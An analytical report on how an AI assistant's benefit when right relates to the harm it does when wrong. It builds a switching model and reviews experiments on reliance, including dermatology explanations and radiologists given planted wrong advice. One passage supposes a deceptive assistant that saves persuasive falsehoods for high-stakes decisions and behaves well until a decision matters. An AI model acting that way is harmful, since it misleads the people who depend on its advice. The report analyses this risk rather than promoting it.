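# Can an AI assistant's benefit be separated from the harm it does when it is wrong?

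## What it means for benefit and harm to be linked

Correct advice from an AI assistant prevents some mistakes people would otherwise have made, and wrong advice misleads some people who would otherwise have been right. Both happen to doctors reading scans, programmers accepting suggested code and forecasters looking at a machine's probabilities. Making people warier of the assistant reduces how often it misleads them, but it also leads them to ignore the assistant more often when it is right.

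Suppose a traveller uses a tool that labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One day she believes a glowing review that is fake. The tool labels it fake, so she books a different hotel. The next day she believes a genuine review of another hotel. The tool wrongly labels that one fake too, and she passes over a good hotel. Both times she deferred to the tool because she assumed it was more accurate than she was. If she had trusted her own judgment instead, she would have booked the good hotel, but also the bad one.

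### Benefit, harm and the break-even point

To measure both effects, an experimenter has to sort the questions by whether the assistant gets them right, and has to know how people do on each group without help. Unaided accuracy is how often people are right without the assistant, on a stated set of questions. Write u_R for unaided accuracy on the questions the assistant gets right, and u_W for unaided accuracy on the questions it gets wrong. Write a_R and a_W for people's accuracy on the same two groups when they have the assistant. The benefit when right, B, and the harm when wrong, H, are then

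B = a_R − u_R

H = u_W − a_W

If the assistant gets a share p of all questions right, the overall change in people's accuracy is

pB − (1 − p)H

The two terms cancel when pB = (1 − p)H. Solving for p gives the break-even accuracy, the share of questions the assistant must get right before it does any good on average:

p = H/(B + H)

If an assistant's right answers gain people 10 points and its wrong answers lose them 30, it has to be right three times in four for the gains and losses to cancel out.

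Benefit and harm are linked when a design change that lowers one lowers the other in proportion. They are separable when some design lowers the harm by a clearly larger share than the benefit. Neither definition depends on accuracy, because B is a rate per question the assistant gets right and H is a rate per question it gets wrong. A developer who raises the accuracy, p, makes the harm rarer, which is worth having, but a person who meets one of the remaining wrong answers is no safer than before and may be less safe. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, citing earlier experiments, that people tend to over-rely quickly on automation that performs well.

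### A model of switching

The simplest model that yields both numbers follows the people whom advice can move. On questions the assistant gets right, a share 1 − u_R of people would be wrong alone, and s_R is how often those people adopt the right advice. On questions it gets wrong, a share u_W would be right alone, and s_W is how often those people adopt the wrong advice. The model assumes that everyone else ends up no better and no worse. Then

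B = s_R(1 − u_R)

H = s_W·u_W

Discrimination is a person's ability to adopt right advice more often than wrong advice, which in the model means an s_R larger than s_W. Someone with no discrimination gives way equally often in both cases. The switching rate then cancels out of the ratio of harm to benefit:

H/B = u_W/(1 − u_R)

The ratio of benefit to harm then depends only on the unaided accuracies. A warning label that halves people's readiness to switch halves both benefit and harm, and a more confident tone that doubles it doubles both, so neither persuasion nor caution changes the ratio. To change it, a designer has to make s_R and s_W differ or change which questions the assistant answers.

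Suppose people working alone are right 70% of the time, both on questions the assistant gets right and on those it gets wrong. The assistant is right 80% of the time, and people adopt its answer half the time when doing so would change whether they are right. The benefit when the assistant is right, B, is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the harm when it is wrong, H, is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Over 100 questions, the assistant corrects 12 answers and spoils 7, so accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. Nobody in the example is especially gullible, but H is more than twice B because people who are usually right have more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

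| Switching rates | B | H | H/B | Net change | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_R = s_W = 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 2.3 | +0.025 | 70% |
| s_R = s_W = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 2.3 | +0.05 | 70% |
| s_R = s_W = 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.3 | +0.10 | 70% |
| s_R = 0.5, s_W = 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 1.2 | +0.085 | 54% |

Halving both rates cuts the net gain from 5 points to 2.5. Halving only s_W raises it from 5 points to 8.5 and lets a much worse assistant break even.

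When the two rates both equal s, the net effect simplifies to s(p − U), where U is people's unaided accuracy over all the questions. An assistant therefore helps people who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones only if it is more accurate than they are. If it is, they do best by always following it, though they still cannot do better than the assistant alone. Being more cautious lowers their average accuracy, even though it spares them some of the assistant's errors.

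Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same ceiling in a different way. They distinguish how much people rely on an assistant from how well they choose when to rely on it. In their example, an assistant is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no recommendations and a person accepts 7 of the 10. The person's accuracy can range from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven they accept. Someone who accepts at random can expect 58%. In general, that person's expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice accepted and never exceeds the assistant's. Random acceptance is a harsher condition than equal switching rates, because it assumes that people end up agreeing with right and wrong advice equally often. A person with s_R = s_W still agrees with right advice more often, because her own first answer frequently matches it.

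### What experiments measure

Both switching rates have published counterparts. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) define relative AI reliance, which is s_R, as the share of cases in which a person changes to the right answer when their first answer is wrong and the advice is right. They define relative self-reliance, which is 1 − s_W, as the share of cases in which a person keeps the right answer when their first answer is right and the advice is wrong. Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the assistant agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*.

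Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on fake hotel reviews. About 200 people judged 16 reviews each, first alone and then after seeing the tool's label. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The authors took the second figure as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong, but participants also kept their own answer about 70% of the time when the advice was right and they were wrong. They switched at nearly the same rate when the advice was right (s_R = 0.30) as when it was wrong (s_W = 0.28), so they hardly discriminated between the two.

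The experimenters picked the reviews so that the tool was right on exactly half of them, while participants alone were right on 55.5%. With a switching rate near 0.29, s(p − U) predicts a loss of about 1.6 points, and the measured loss was 1.56. On the full range of reviews, the tool was right 86% of the time, so the same switching rates would add about nine points, provided people were equally good alone on both kinds of review. An experiment that oversamples the assistant's errors can measure s_R and s_W well and still give a badly misleading net effect.

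A second group in the same experiment saw the words that had most influenced the tool's label. Relative AI reliance rose to 38.9% and relative self-reliance fell to 69.5%, which makes s_R 0.39 and s_W 0.31. These figures are too noisy to show that benefit and harm are separable, even though the benefit rose by nearly a third and the harm by less than a tenth. The gap between s_R and s_W widened by about seven percentage points, but the standard errors on the four rates, about three points each, give that change an uncertainty of roughly six points.

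Results from other experiments with explanations look more like a link between benefit and harm. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed people similar examples led them to take more right advice than explanations that listed influential features (higher relative AI reliance), and more wrong advice than no explanation (lower relative self-reliance). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. An overall score can rise just because people follow a mostly right assistant more often.

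Schoeffer and colleagues warn that the two-step procedure may anchor people on the answer they have already given, and that in much real work nobody writes down an independent answer before seeing the assistant's. Switching rates from the laboratory may therefore be too low for everyday use. To get the everyday figure, an experimenter can have one group work alone and another work with the assistant from the start. This design gives B and H directly, but it doesn't show how any one person changed their mind.

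A further trap lies in the most common way of reporting results. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten looked only at final decisions, counting how often people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Readers naturally compare the two accuracies and take a large gap, a_R − a_W, as proof that the assistant is leading people by the nose. But the gap has three parts:

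a_R − a_W = B + H + (u_R − u_W)

The last part is the difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions, which doesn't depend on advice. If people alone are right on 90% of the questions the assistant gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, because the same questions are hard for both, the gap is 50 points before people see any advice. The worked example above also has a 50-point gap, 85% against 35%, but the assistant caused all of it. A design that raises B by ten points and lowers H by ten leaves the gap unchanged.

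Counts of overreliance have a milder version of the problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, which includes adopting a system's output when it is wrong. Some people who do this would have been wrong without the system too, so they count as over-relying but add nothing to H.

### Why a rational user still loses on some questions

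A perfectly rational person who understands how reliable an assistant is never expects its advice to make her less accurate. Whatever the assistant says, she picks the answer that is then most probable, and the answer she would have given without the advice is always among her options. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses this kind of reasoner as a benchmark, comparing people's results with those of someone who optimally combines the information in the human's prediction with the information in the AI's.

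The guarantee covers only the average. If the questions are yes-or-no and the errors are independent, the person who is right 70% of the time and the assistant that is right 80% of the time disagree on 38 questions in 100. The assistant is right on 24 of these and the person on 14, so her rational policy is to defer to it every time. She gains 24 correct answers and loses 14. Her harm when the assistant is wrong is 0.7, the largest it can be, yet she has made no mistake in reasoning, because she cannot know which of the disagreements are the 14.

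Now suppose she knows which questions she finds easy. On half of them she is right 90% of the time, and on the other half she guesses and is right 50% of the time, so her unaided accuracy is still 70%. When she and the assistant disagree on an easy question, the assistant is right only 31% of the time, so she should keep her own answer. When they disagree on a hard one, it is right 80% of the time, so she should follow it. Her accuracy rises to 85%, higher than either achieves alone. Compared with always following the assistant, her benefit falls by a sixth, from 0.30 to 0.25, while her harm falls by almost two thirds, from 0.70 to 0.25.

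The numbers in the example are invented, and real people are often poor judges of what they know. But the example shows that benefit and harm are not linked by mathematical necessity. They can be separated if the user has some information about whether she or the assistant is more likely to be wrong when they disagree. The user in the example could rely on her own confidence, but when users lack such information, the assistant's design has to provide it.

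### Three kinds of worst case

When most people worry about bad advice, they are thinking of the worst case rather than the average. The worst case can mean a single wrong answer, a run of wrong answers, or an assistant that tries to mislead, and a design that guards against one may do little about the others.

The relevant harm from a single wrong answer is counterfactual harm, which occurs when a person who would have been right alone is wrong with the assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up. If the lawyers had looked up the precedents themselves, they could hardly have cited cases that did not exist. In the switching model, H is the frequency of counterfactual harm on questions the assistant gets wrong, and some formal methods limit that frequency directly.

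A run of wrong answers is worse than the same number of errors scattered about, because no corrections come in between. During the run, people lose H on every question, however good the assistant's long-term record. With the figures used above, twenty wrong answers in a row turn seven of people's right answers into wrong ones and correct none of their mistakes. Such runs are not unusual. Von Felten and colleagues gave 46 lay people a tool for telling colds, influenza and dengue fever apart, and one version had learned from data with far too many dengue cases. A tool like this repeatedly errs in the same direction. The biased version disrupted people's ability to match their reliance to the tool's performance. People also neglected how rare a disease is, and this neglect and the tool's bias reinforced each other. If users gradually adopt a tool's bias, their answers before advice get worse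 too, so an experimenter who uses those answers as the baseline will understate the harm.

An assistant that tries to mislead can choose what to be wrong about and how to argue for it. Aiming its falsehoods at questions people would have got right matters little by itself. Suppose it does this with 20 falsehoods in 100 questions and is right on the other 80. At a switching rate of one half, it spoils ten answers instead of seven. But it must then be right on every question people would have got wrong, so it corrects fifteen answers instead of twelve, and the net gain is still five. Persuasive falsehoods and high stakes are more dangerous. If its falsehoods are so well argued that s_W rises to 1 while s_R stays at 0.5, it spoils fourteen answers instead of seven and still corrects twelve, so people are worse off even though the assistant is right four times in five. If it saves its falsehoods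 for high-stakes decisions, a count of right answers will miss most of the damage. The rational user's guarantee also fails here, because it depends on her knowing how the assistant behaves, and a deceptive assistant can behave well until a decision matters.

### Where the claim of a link comes from

The idea that help and harm rise together comes from earlier research on automation in cockpits and control rooms, where engineers call it the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Its main support is a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch and colleagues published in 2014. They collected 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, ranked the systems within each experiment from least to most automated, and calculated the correlation between rank and people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the automation worked, people performed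 better with more of it, with an average correlation of 0.51. When it broke down and operators had to take over by hand, those with more automation performed worse, with an average correlation of −0.34. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that performance when automation works trades off directly against performance when it fails, and that designers can design for only one of them.

That is evidence that help and harm increase together. It is weaker evidence that they increase in proportion, because rank correlations do not show how much harm comes with a given amount of help. The individual experiments also vary. One from 2011 shows a perfect correlation in both directions, and one from 2005 shows none in either. The meta-analysis also found that the damage was most likely when a design crossed from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action, which suggests that the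 increase may not be proportional. If failures do little harm up to that boundary, a designer can add a good deal of help below it without adding much harm.

The harm in these failure trials also differs from the harm defined above because the operators had lost their automation and had to manage without it. They struggled because their skills were rusty or they poorly understood what the system was doing. When a doctor sees a wrong diagnosis on the screen, the assistant is still running and its output sounds as confident as before. A design might fix one of these problems without affecting the other.

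Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect where it ought to matter most. They put expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant, gave them realistic control tasks and did not find the trade-off. They had doubts about the theory already. In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning granted that Onnasch and colleagues had selected their studies reasonably, but they held that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and that nobody should expect to deduce performance in the first from data on the second. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, answered that features of the simulation and its measures made it a poor test. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

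A single experiment that finds no effect may have missed a real one, and a pattern averaged over 18 experiments, many of them on simplified tasks, may not hold for a trained crew. Some people who accept the lumberjack effect do not treat it as fixed. Slides hosted by NASA present the trade-off as a general rule but add that transparency can reduce the problems when automation fails, because it helps operators keep track of what is going on. If transparency does this without slowing operators down when the automation is working, it reduces the harm and preserves the benefit.

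## Skin-disease diagnosis with explanations from a language model

Designers often attach explanations to an AI's output, hoping to help people catch its mistakes. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether this works with photographs of skin disease. They compared four forms of advice and recorded participants' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 with the same main figures under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

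### The two experiments

In the first experiment, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They had read a short guide to the warning signs and tried two practice questions. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 photographs.

In the second, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, most likely first. The software completed their entries from a list of 445 conditions. The main results concern four diseases: atopic dermatitis (a common eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash), Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer). A separate group of 320 medical students did the same task.

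Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and how confident it was. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction, three similar photographs from the AI's training data, or a few bullet points of written reasons. The written reasons came from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images but had no part in the diagnosis. The researchers gave it the photograph and the AI's diagnosis and told it to explain that diagnosis, listing only criteria it was certain of. They did the same when the diagnosis was wrong, so participants read a confident case for cancer even when there was none. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the tone more confident.

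The experimenters also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. In the person-first order, participants made a diagnosis alone, then saw the advice and answered again. In the AI-first order, they saw the advice along with the photograph, answered, and then answered again with the advice hidden. Only the person-first order includes a diagnosis made before seeing the advice, so the benefits and harms below come from that order.

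### Lay people followed more and discriminated no better

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% of the time with the AI. All four forms of advice helped on average. Written reasons helped most, but they also did the most harm when the AI was wrong.

| Form of advice | B (points) | H (points) | H/B | Break-even accuracy | Net gain, calculated | Net gain, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
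| Prediction only | 8.6 | 14.6 | 1.7 | 63% | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Heat map | 9.5 | 15.3 | 1.6 | 62% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Similar images | 10.9 | 17.0 | 1.6 | 61% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Written reasons | 13.4 | 21.1 | 1.6 | 61% | 7.7 | 7.7 |

Xu and colleagues report B, H and the net gains in the last column. The ratios, break-even accuracies and calculated gains are this report's own, from the formulas for break-even accuracy and net gain with p equal to 10/12. For written reasons, the calculated net gain is 11.2 − 3.5, or 7.7 points. The calculated and reported gains agree to within a tenth of a point in every row, which helps confirm that B and H mean the same thing in the paper as in the formulas.

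The values in the two middle columns barely change. Adding written reasons to a bare prediction raised the benefit by more than half and the harm by almost half. A developer who removed the reasons to reduce harm would cut the harm by 31% but also cut the benefit by 36%. Benefit and harm were linked across these four designs because the form of explanation changed how much people followed the AI but hardly changed how well they told its right advice from its wrong advice.

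Even without written reasons, lay people may have had a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong. If lay people alone were equally accurate on the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong, equal rates of switching to right and wrong advice would make the harm 2.3 times the benefit. The observed ratio is about 1.6. On the same assumption, written reasons raised the rate of switching to right advice, s_R, from 0.28 to 0.44 and to wrong advice, s_W, from 0.21 to 0.30. But photographs that a classifier gets wrong may well be hard for people too. If lay people alone were right on 76% of the photographs the AI got right and 38% of those it got wrong, the ratio would be 1.6 even if they couldn't tell right advice from wrong.

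The data are also too noisy to show that the ratios are as close as they look. After adjusting for participants' age, sex and other characteristics, Xu and colleagues found that written reasons added 5.1 points of benefit and 6.2 points of harm compared with a bare prediction. Neither increase was statistically significant, but their sum, an 11.3-point wider gap between results with right and wrong advice, was (p = 0.03). This is fair evidence that written reasons made lay people follow the AI more. The evidence that the ratio stayed the same is weaker, and the study could easily have missed a form of explanation that changed the break-even accuracy by five points.

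Xu and colleagues suggest that people follow prose because it takes little effort to understand. Readers have to interpret a heat map or compare similar photographs, but a sentence about an irregular border gives them a finished argument and may lead them to see the border as irregular. The quality of the argument seems to have mattered less. Three medical experts rated the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poor, lay people still gained about 9 points more from written reasons than from similar images, and 11 more than from heat maps. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was rated highly, people lost 12 points more with written reasons than with heat maps.

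The switching model would predict this for an explanation that contains no information about whether the advice is right. GPT-4V received the same instructions for right and wrong labels, so its text could reveal a wrong label only by accident. For instance, it might describe a feature that plainly wasn't in the picture, but a lay person would struggle to notice even that.

Written explanations can do better when readers can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which supplies all the information needed to judge each argument. With a bare prediction, participants were right on 62.5% of the questions the AI got right and 27.5% of those it got wrong. With a language model's explanation, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Both groups should have had about the same unaided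 accuracy, so the explanation raised the benefit by roughly 27 points and lowered the harm by roughly 20. The test statistics imply fewer than a hundred participants, and the effect is too large to take at face value from so small a group. Still, the effect is in the opposite direction from the one in the skin experiment. The obvious difference is that readers can check a logical argument without knowing any law, but need some dermatology to check a claim about a lesion.

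### What the average gain for lay people leaves out

Almost all of the improvement came from harmless moles. With the AI's help, accuracy on moles rose by 11.1 points, while accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which could be chance. The benefit was mostly fewer false alarms. B and H count a false alarm and a missed melanoma as one error each, although a missed melanoma is worse for the patient.

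The gain also depends on the AI being right five times in six, an accuracy the researchers set by choosing which photographs to use. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the senior researchers, says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT's news office, that a model hurts people more when it is wrong than it helps them when it is right, and that the team was able to train very good models for this task. If lay people's switching rates had stayed the same, all four forms of advice would have left them slightly worse off at 60% accuracy.

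Someone who photographs a mole at home and asks a chatbot about it also gets a fluent explanation, but perhaps from a less accurate AI than the one in the experiment. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026) tested two leading language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 200 biopsied lesions. Each picked the right diagnosis out of six for 42% of them. A convolutional neural network (CNN), an image classifier with a design from 2015, was right for 62%. These figures can't be compared directly with the break-even accuracy of 61%, because choosing among six options is harder than choosing between two, and every lesion had already worried a clinician enough to order a biopsy. But they are a reason not to assume that a chatbot would exceed the break-even accuracy by as much as the AI in the experiment did.

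### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

The physicians' results look like the separation that designers want. Correct advice helped them a great deal, and wrong advice changed their accuracy by no more than about two points, whatever the form of explanation. Xu and colleagues call the physicians resilient. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) already cites the finding as evidence that deference to AI is not inevitable.

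The physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time before they saw any advice, which limited how large H could be. If they were about as accurate on the photographs the AI got wrong as on the rest, H could not have exceeded about 11.5 points, even if they had followed the AI every time. Lay people started near 70%, so their accuracy could fall six times as far.

The switching model shows that wrong advice would have done little harm in the second experiment even if physicians couldn't tell it from right advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time and raised physicians' accuracy by 21.4 points overall. If nearly all of that gain came from right advice, B was about 27 points. Physicians alone were wrong on about 88% of the photographs, so they adopted right advice in roughly three in ten of the cases they would otherwise have got wrong. If they gave up right answers for wrong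 advice at the same rate, H would be only 0.3 × 11.5, or about 3.5 points, because they were right alone on only about 11.5% of the photographs.

An experiment of this size could hardly have detected that. If half of the 153 physicians answered first and each saw two or three wrong predictions, together they gave about 20 correct answers that wrong advice could then change. At a switching rate of 0.3, six of those answers would become wrong. Even the comparison between written reasons and a bare prediction under wrong advice has a 95% confidence interval running from a 9-point loss to a 15-point gain. The result is therefore consistent with physicians recognizing the AI's errors, but also with their being unable to tell its errors from its correct predictions.

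The paper's supplement reports a coefficient of −0.349 for wrong advice. This measures how much less physicians' accuracy changed with wrong advice than with right advice, and nearly all of that difference is the benefit they missed. The supplement presents the coefficient as confirmation that physicians' performance drops, which makes the floor easy to miss, since people who are right 11.5% of the time cannot drop by 35 points.

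Accuracy also doesn't capture a switch from one wrong diagnosis to another, which is possible in an open-ended task. A lay person choosing between mole and melanoma can't make such a switch, because if they and the AI are both wrong, they already agree. But a physician who wrongly suspects eczema can switch to the AI's equally wrong diagnosis of Lyme disease. The score stays at zero, but the patient may get a different unnecessary treatment. Physicians were wrong about nine times in ten, so there was plenty of room for this kind of overreliance.

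If the physicians were resisting the AI's advice, doing so also meant missing correct diagnoses. About 33% of their final first choices were right, compared with 79% for the AI. Their lists of three did better, with the share that included the right diagnosis rising from 16.1% to 59.6%, so many physicians seem to have listed the AI's diagnosis without ranking it first. That may be sensible in a clinic, where a doctor can order a test before committing to a diagnosis.

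### Evidence from the students and from confidence

Two other findings bear on whether the physicians were discriminating. Medical students did the same task and relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. If the task's difficulty fully explained the physicians' apparent resistance, the students should have appeared just as resistant. Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, those who were right on some of the photographs the AI got right but on none of those it got wrong. After adjustment, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

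The comparison supports a real effect of expertise, but its measure of deference is poor. It classifies people by their results, so someone who ignores the AI can still look deferential by being wrong on the same photographs. If those photographs are no harder than the others, someone who ignores the AI and is right 70% of the time has a 9% chance of getting two of them wrong. For someone who is right 11.5% of the time, the chance is 78%. People who know less will therefore look more deferential even if they trust the AI no more than others do, and some of the gap between students and physicians may be due to a difference in knowledge.

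The results on confidence are more encouraging. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was only 0.08 without the AI, but 0.49 with written reasons. When the AI's prediction was wrong, the correlation also held up better with written reasons than with the other forms of advice. If fluent explanations had simply persuaded physicians, they should have become confident in wrong answers, as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that lay people often did. Confidence that tracks accuracy is also the kind of information that can separate benefit from harm. But a correlation calculated on photographs that nearly everyone got wrong depends on a handful of right answers, and the closer match between confidence and accuracy did not produce better diagnoses.

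On average, written reasons helped the physicians least. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written reasons and by 25.8 with a bare prediction. Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. This is true of the averages, but DHInsights points out that the difference was not statistically significant. Lay people gained the most from written reasons, but the contrast with physicians is suggestive at best.

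### The most deferential users started lowest

Among lay people, deferential participants started with 65.8% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for the others. Among physicians, the gap was about 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the users who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. Part of this pattern again comes from how deference is defined, which makes less accurate people look more deferential.

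Deference did not serve these people badly. Deferential lay people gained about 9 points from the AI and the others about 4, which left the two groups nearly level. The paper describes the deferential group as fully compliant, but its members were also turning down correct advice, since they finished at about 75% and would have reached 83% by accepting everything the AI told them.

### Whether the person or the AI goes first

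People who saw the AI's advice first were more accurate on their first answer, since the other group had no advice yet. By the second answer, the difference had disappeared. Lay people who had judged first were 0.5 points more accurate than those who had seen the AI first, while physicians who had judged first were 2.0 points less accurate. Both differences were well within what chance could produce. Hiding the advice and asking lay people to think again barely changed their accuracy, so a second look did not undo the AI's influence.

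Deference did seem to increase when the AI's advice came first. The share of lay people who deferred was 8.4 percentage points higher on average across the four forms of advice. Among physicians who read written reasons, it was 19 points higher, which Columbia DBMI presents as the weak point in the firewall. Neither increase was statistically significant after adjustment, and physicians who saw only a prediction showed no adjusted increase. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

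If the change in deference is real, the advice to ask people to answer first is better than it sounds. For 8.4% more lay people in the AI-first group to miss both of the AI's errors, harm has to be about 4 points higher there. Because the AI is right five times as often as it is wrong, a rise in benefit of only 0.8 points would keep overall accuracy level. Taken at face value, then, asking people to answer first removes about a fifth of the harm and well under a tenth of the benefit, which would make the two separable. If both had fallen by a fifth, the person-first group would have been about 1.5 points less accurate than the AI-first group. The confidence interval for that difference runs from 1.7 points less accurate to 2.6 points more, so it is consistent with either possibility.

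## Doctors given deliberately or accidentally wrong advice

The dermatology experiment could not settle whether physicians resist wrong advice, because they were rarely right without advice and so their accuracy could not fall much. Other researchers have given doctors cases they can usually solve, and several wrote the wrong advice themselves instead of waiting for an AI to make mistakes. This lets them give one group right advice and another group wrong advice on the same case, so differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison and the gap between the groups is B + H.

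The gap between doctors given correct advice and doctors given wrong advice combines the benefit of the correct advice with the harm of the wrong advice. Separating the two requires a third group of doctors working alone. Two of the most striking results in this literature come from experiments without such a group.

### Mammograms with a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a category presented as an AI's suggestion, though no AI had produced it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

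The least experienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, both describe accuracy as falling from the first figure to the second. But the first figure is accuracy with correct help, and the readers' accuracy without AI could have been anywhere between the two.

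The switching model offers one way to divide the gap between a_R and a_W. Suppose the wrong suggestions fell on mammograms of average difficulty, and readers switched to right and wrong suggestions at the same rate, s. If u is unaided accuracy, then a_R = u + s(1 − u) and a_W = u − su. The gap a_R − a_W therefore equals s, and unaided accuracy is a_W/(1 − s).

| Readers | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Gap (points) | Implied unaided accuracy | Implied B (points) | Implied H (points) |
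|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least experienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 | 49% | 30 | 30 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 | 57% | 24 | 32 |
| Most experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 | 72% | 10 | 26 |

On these assumptions, experience gave little protection against wrong advice. The most experienced readers switched less often, but they had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. As a result, they benefited two thirds less than the novices but were harmed only about a tenth less. If they could partly recognise wrong suggestions, their unaided accuracy was below 72% and the harm was smaller. With five readers and no baseline, the data can't show whether they could.

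Two other imaging experiments did measure how people performed without AI. In one that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. This harm of 32 percentage points is close to the values in the table, although here the AI misled readers by failing to mark a cancer. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, adds that readers looked less often and for less time when the AI had missed a cancer.

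The other is *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. All three groups started at about the same level, so the difference can't be explained by some groups having less room to fall. This is better evidence that experts resist wrong advice than anything in the dermatology experiment. But there were only 30 readings per group, and even a small shift towards suspicion on the rating scale counted as a loss. The result also shows that benefit can be separated from harm only if the experts gained from the AI's correct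 findings, since a reader who ignores the AI suffers no harm either.

Planted errors are also far more frequent than real ones. Sánchez points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is well above the error rate of systems in clinical use. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (2025) gives a sense of the ordinary balance between benefit and harm. Inexperienced residents, who were right on about 87% of patients on their own, saw an AI's reading of children's X-rays. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. The 1.5% is a direct count of counterfactual harm, and the benefit was nearly three times as large.

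### Physicians trained to expect errors

If doctors follow wrong advice because they don't know how language models fail, teaching them should help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

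Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the other group 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the error-free advice group and 76.1% in the other, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger than these average differences.

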